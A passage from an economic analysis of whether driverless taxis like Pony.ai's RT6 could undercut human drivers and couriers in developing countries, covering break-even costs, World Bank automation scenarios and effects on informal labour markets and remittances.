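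Falling car prices could change this. The RT6 cost 60% less than the previous model, which must have cost about $76,400. The table shows the effect of that fall and of a second 60% fall, with running costs held at $5,100 a year.

| Price of the car | Yearly cost | Break-even pay per driver |
|---|---|---|
| $76,400 (previous model) | $17,800 | $8,900 |
| $30,500 (RT6) | $10,200 | $5,100 |
| $12,200 (after another 60% fall) | $7,100 | $3,600 |

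After another such fall, the car would cost less than two Indian couriers. Pony.ai's recent savings make a complete driverless car for $12,200 more plausible. The company cut the cost of parts for its self-driving equipment by 70% in its latest version, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). Running costs are falling too, with insurance for each of these cars down by 19% at renewal. Remote support staff would also cost less in India than in the United States.

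However, the calculation leaves out some costs. Borrowing to buy the RT6 at 10% interest would add about $1,500 a year, and import duties could add more. Research and other company overheads are also left out. Pony.ai's operating expenses were $76.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $27,700 for each of its taxis, although some of this went on its truck business. Pony.ai makes money on each car in Guangzhou and Shenzhen but loses money as a company. It would have to spread these expenses over many more cars before driverless taxis could pay for themselves in poorer cities.

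Governments can also make automation profitable sooner by taxing labour more heavily than machinery. Arias and colleagues recommend removing such distortions.

### If AI spreads to more manual work

In the World Bank's scenarios for 2035, the share of jobs exposed to AI in low- and middle-income countries depends heavily on whether AI can do physical tasks. In the moderate scenario, 2.5% of the occupations that AI does not yet affect become exposed each year, and the share of exposed jobs reaches 25%. In the advanced scenario, the rate is 10% a year, AI spreads to routine manual work, and more than half of jobs are exposed, including many in farming and manufacturing.

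The World Bank considers the moderate scenario the most likely. But the rates of 2.5% and 10% are assumptions, and they apply to occupations in general. Driverless taxis already operate in some cities, so drivers could face automation well before most other manual workers.

The World Bank also argues that the pace of adoption will matter more than technical progress. It projects that the share of people using AI in developing countries could grow more than tenfold in a decade. That projection is based on the use of ChatGPT, which anyone with a phone can try for free, so it is weak evidence of how soon a taxi company in Lagos or Dhaka would spend $30,500 on a car.

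### If driving and delivery close to newcomers

A platform could offer displaced workers fewer openings without dismissing anyone. The Indian platform with roughly 500,000 couriers needs over 450,000 new ones a year to replace those who leave. If machines took over a fifth of the work in one year, it would need 100,000 fewer couriers and could recruit about 350,000 that year instead of 450,000. Current couriers might notice little change. As with Mexico's corner shops, the loss would fall on people who would otherwise have started.

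Displaced platform workers would probably crowd into other informal trades. Suppose that of every 100 workers, 30 hold formal jobs, two work informally through apps, and 68 do other informal work. The app share is close to Brazil's. If automation displaces three formal workers and both app workers, five people join the 68. By the buffer model's rough calculation, informal earnings then fall by about 7%, compared with about 4% if only the three formal workers had moved. Earnings could fall further if fares went to a foreign car maker instead of to drivers who spend locally.

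Some of these effects could reach poorer countries before driverless taxis do. Many taxi drivers in the Gulf are migrants from South Asia who send money home. If Dubai needs fewer drivers, families in Kerala or Punjab may have less to spend, and some drivers may return home to look for work.

Low pay gives drivers in poor cities some protection from automation. Arias and colleagues point out that when machines replace workers in one industry, wages can fall across the economy, which makes automation less attractive elsewhere. Displaced clerks who take up driving could therefore delay the arrival of driverless cars by making human drivers cheaper. Informal work would continue to absorb people, but the cost of the machine would limit what they could earn. At today's prices, Indian couriers' pay could rise by more than a quarter before a driverless car became cheaper than two couriers. If the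 car's price fell another 60%, they would have to accept about 10% less than they earn now to compete.
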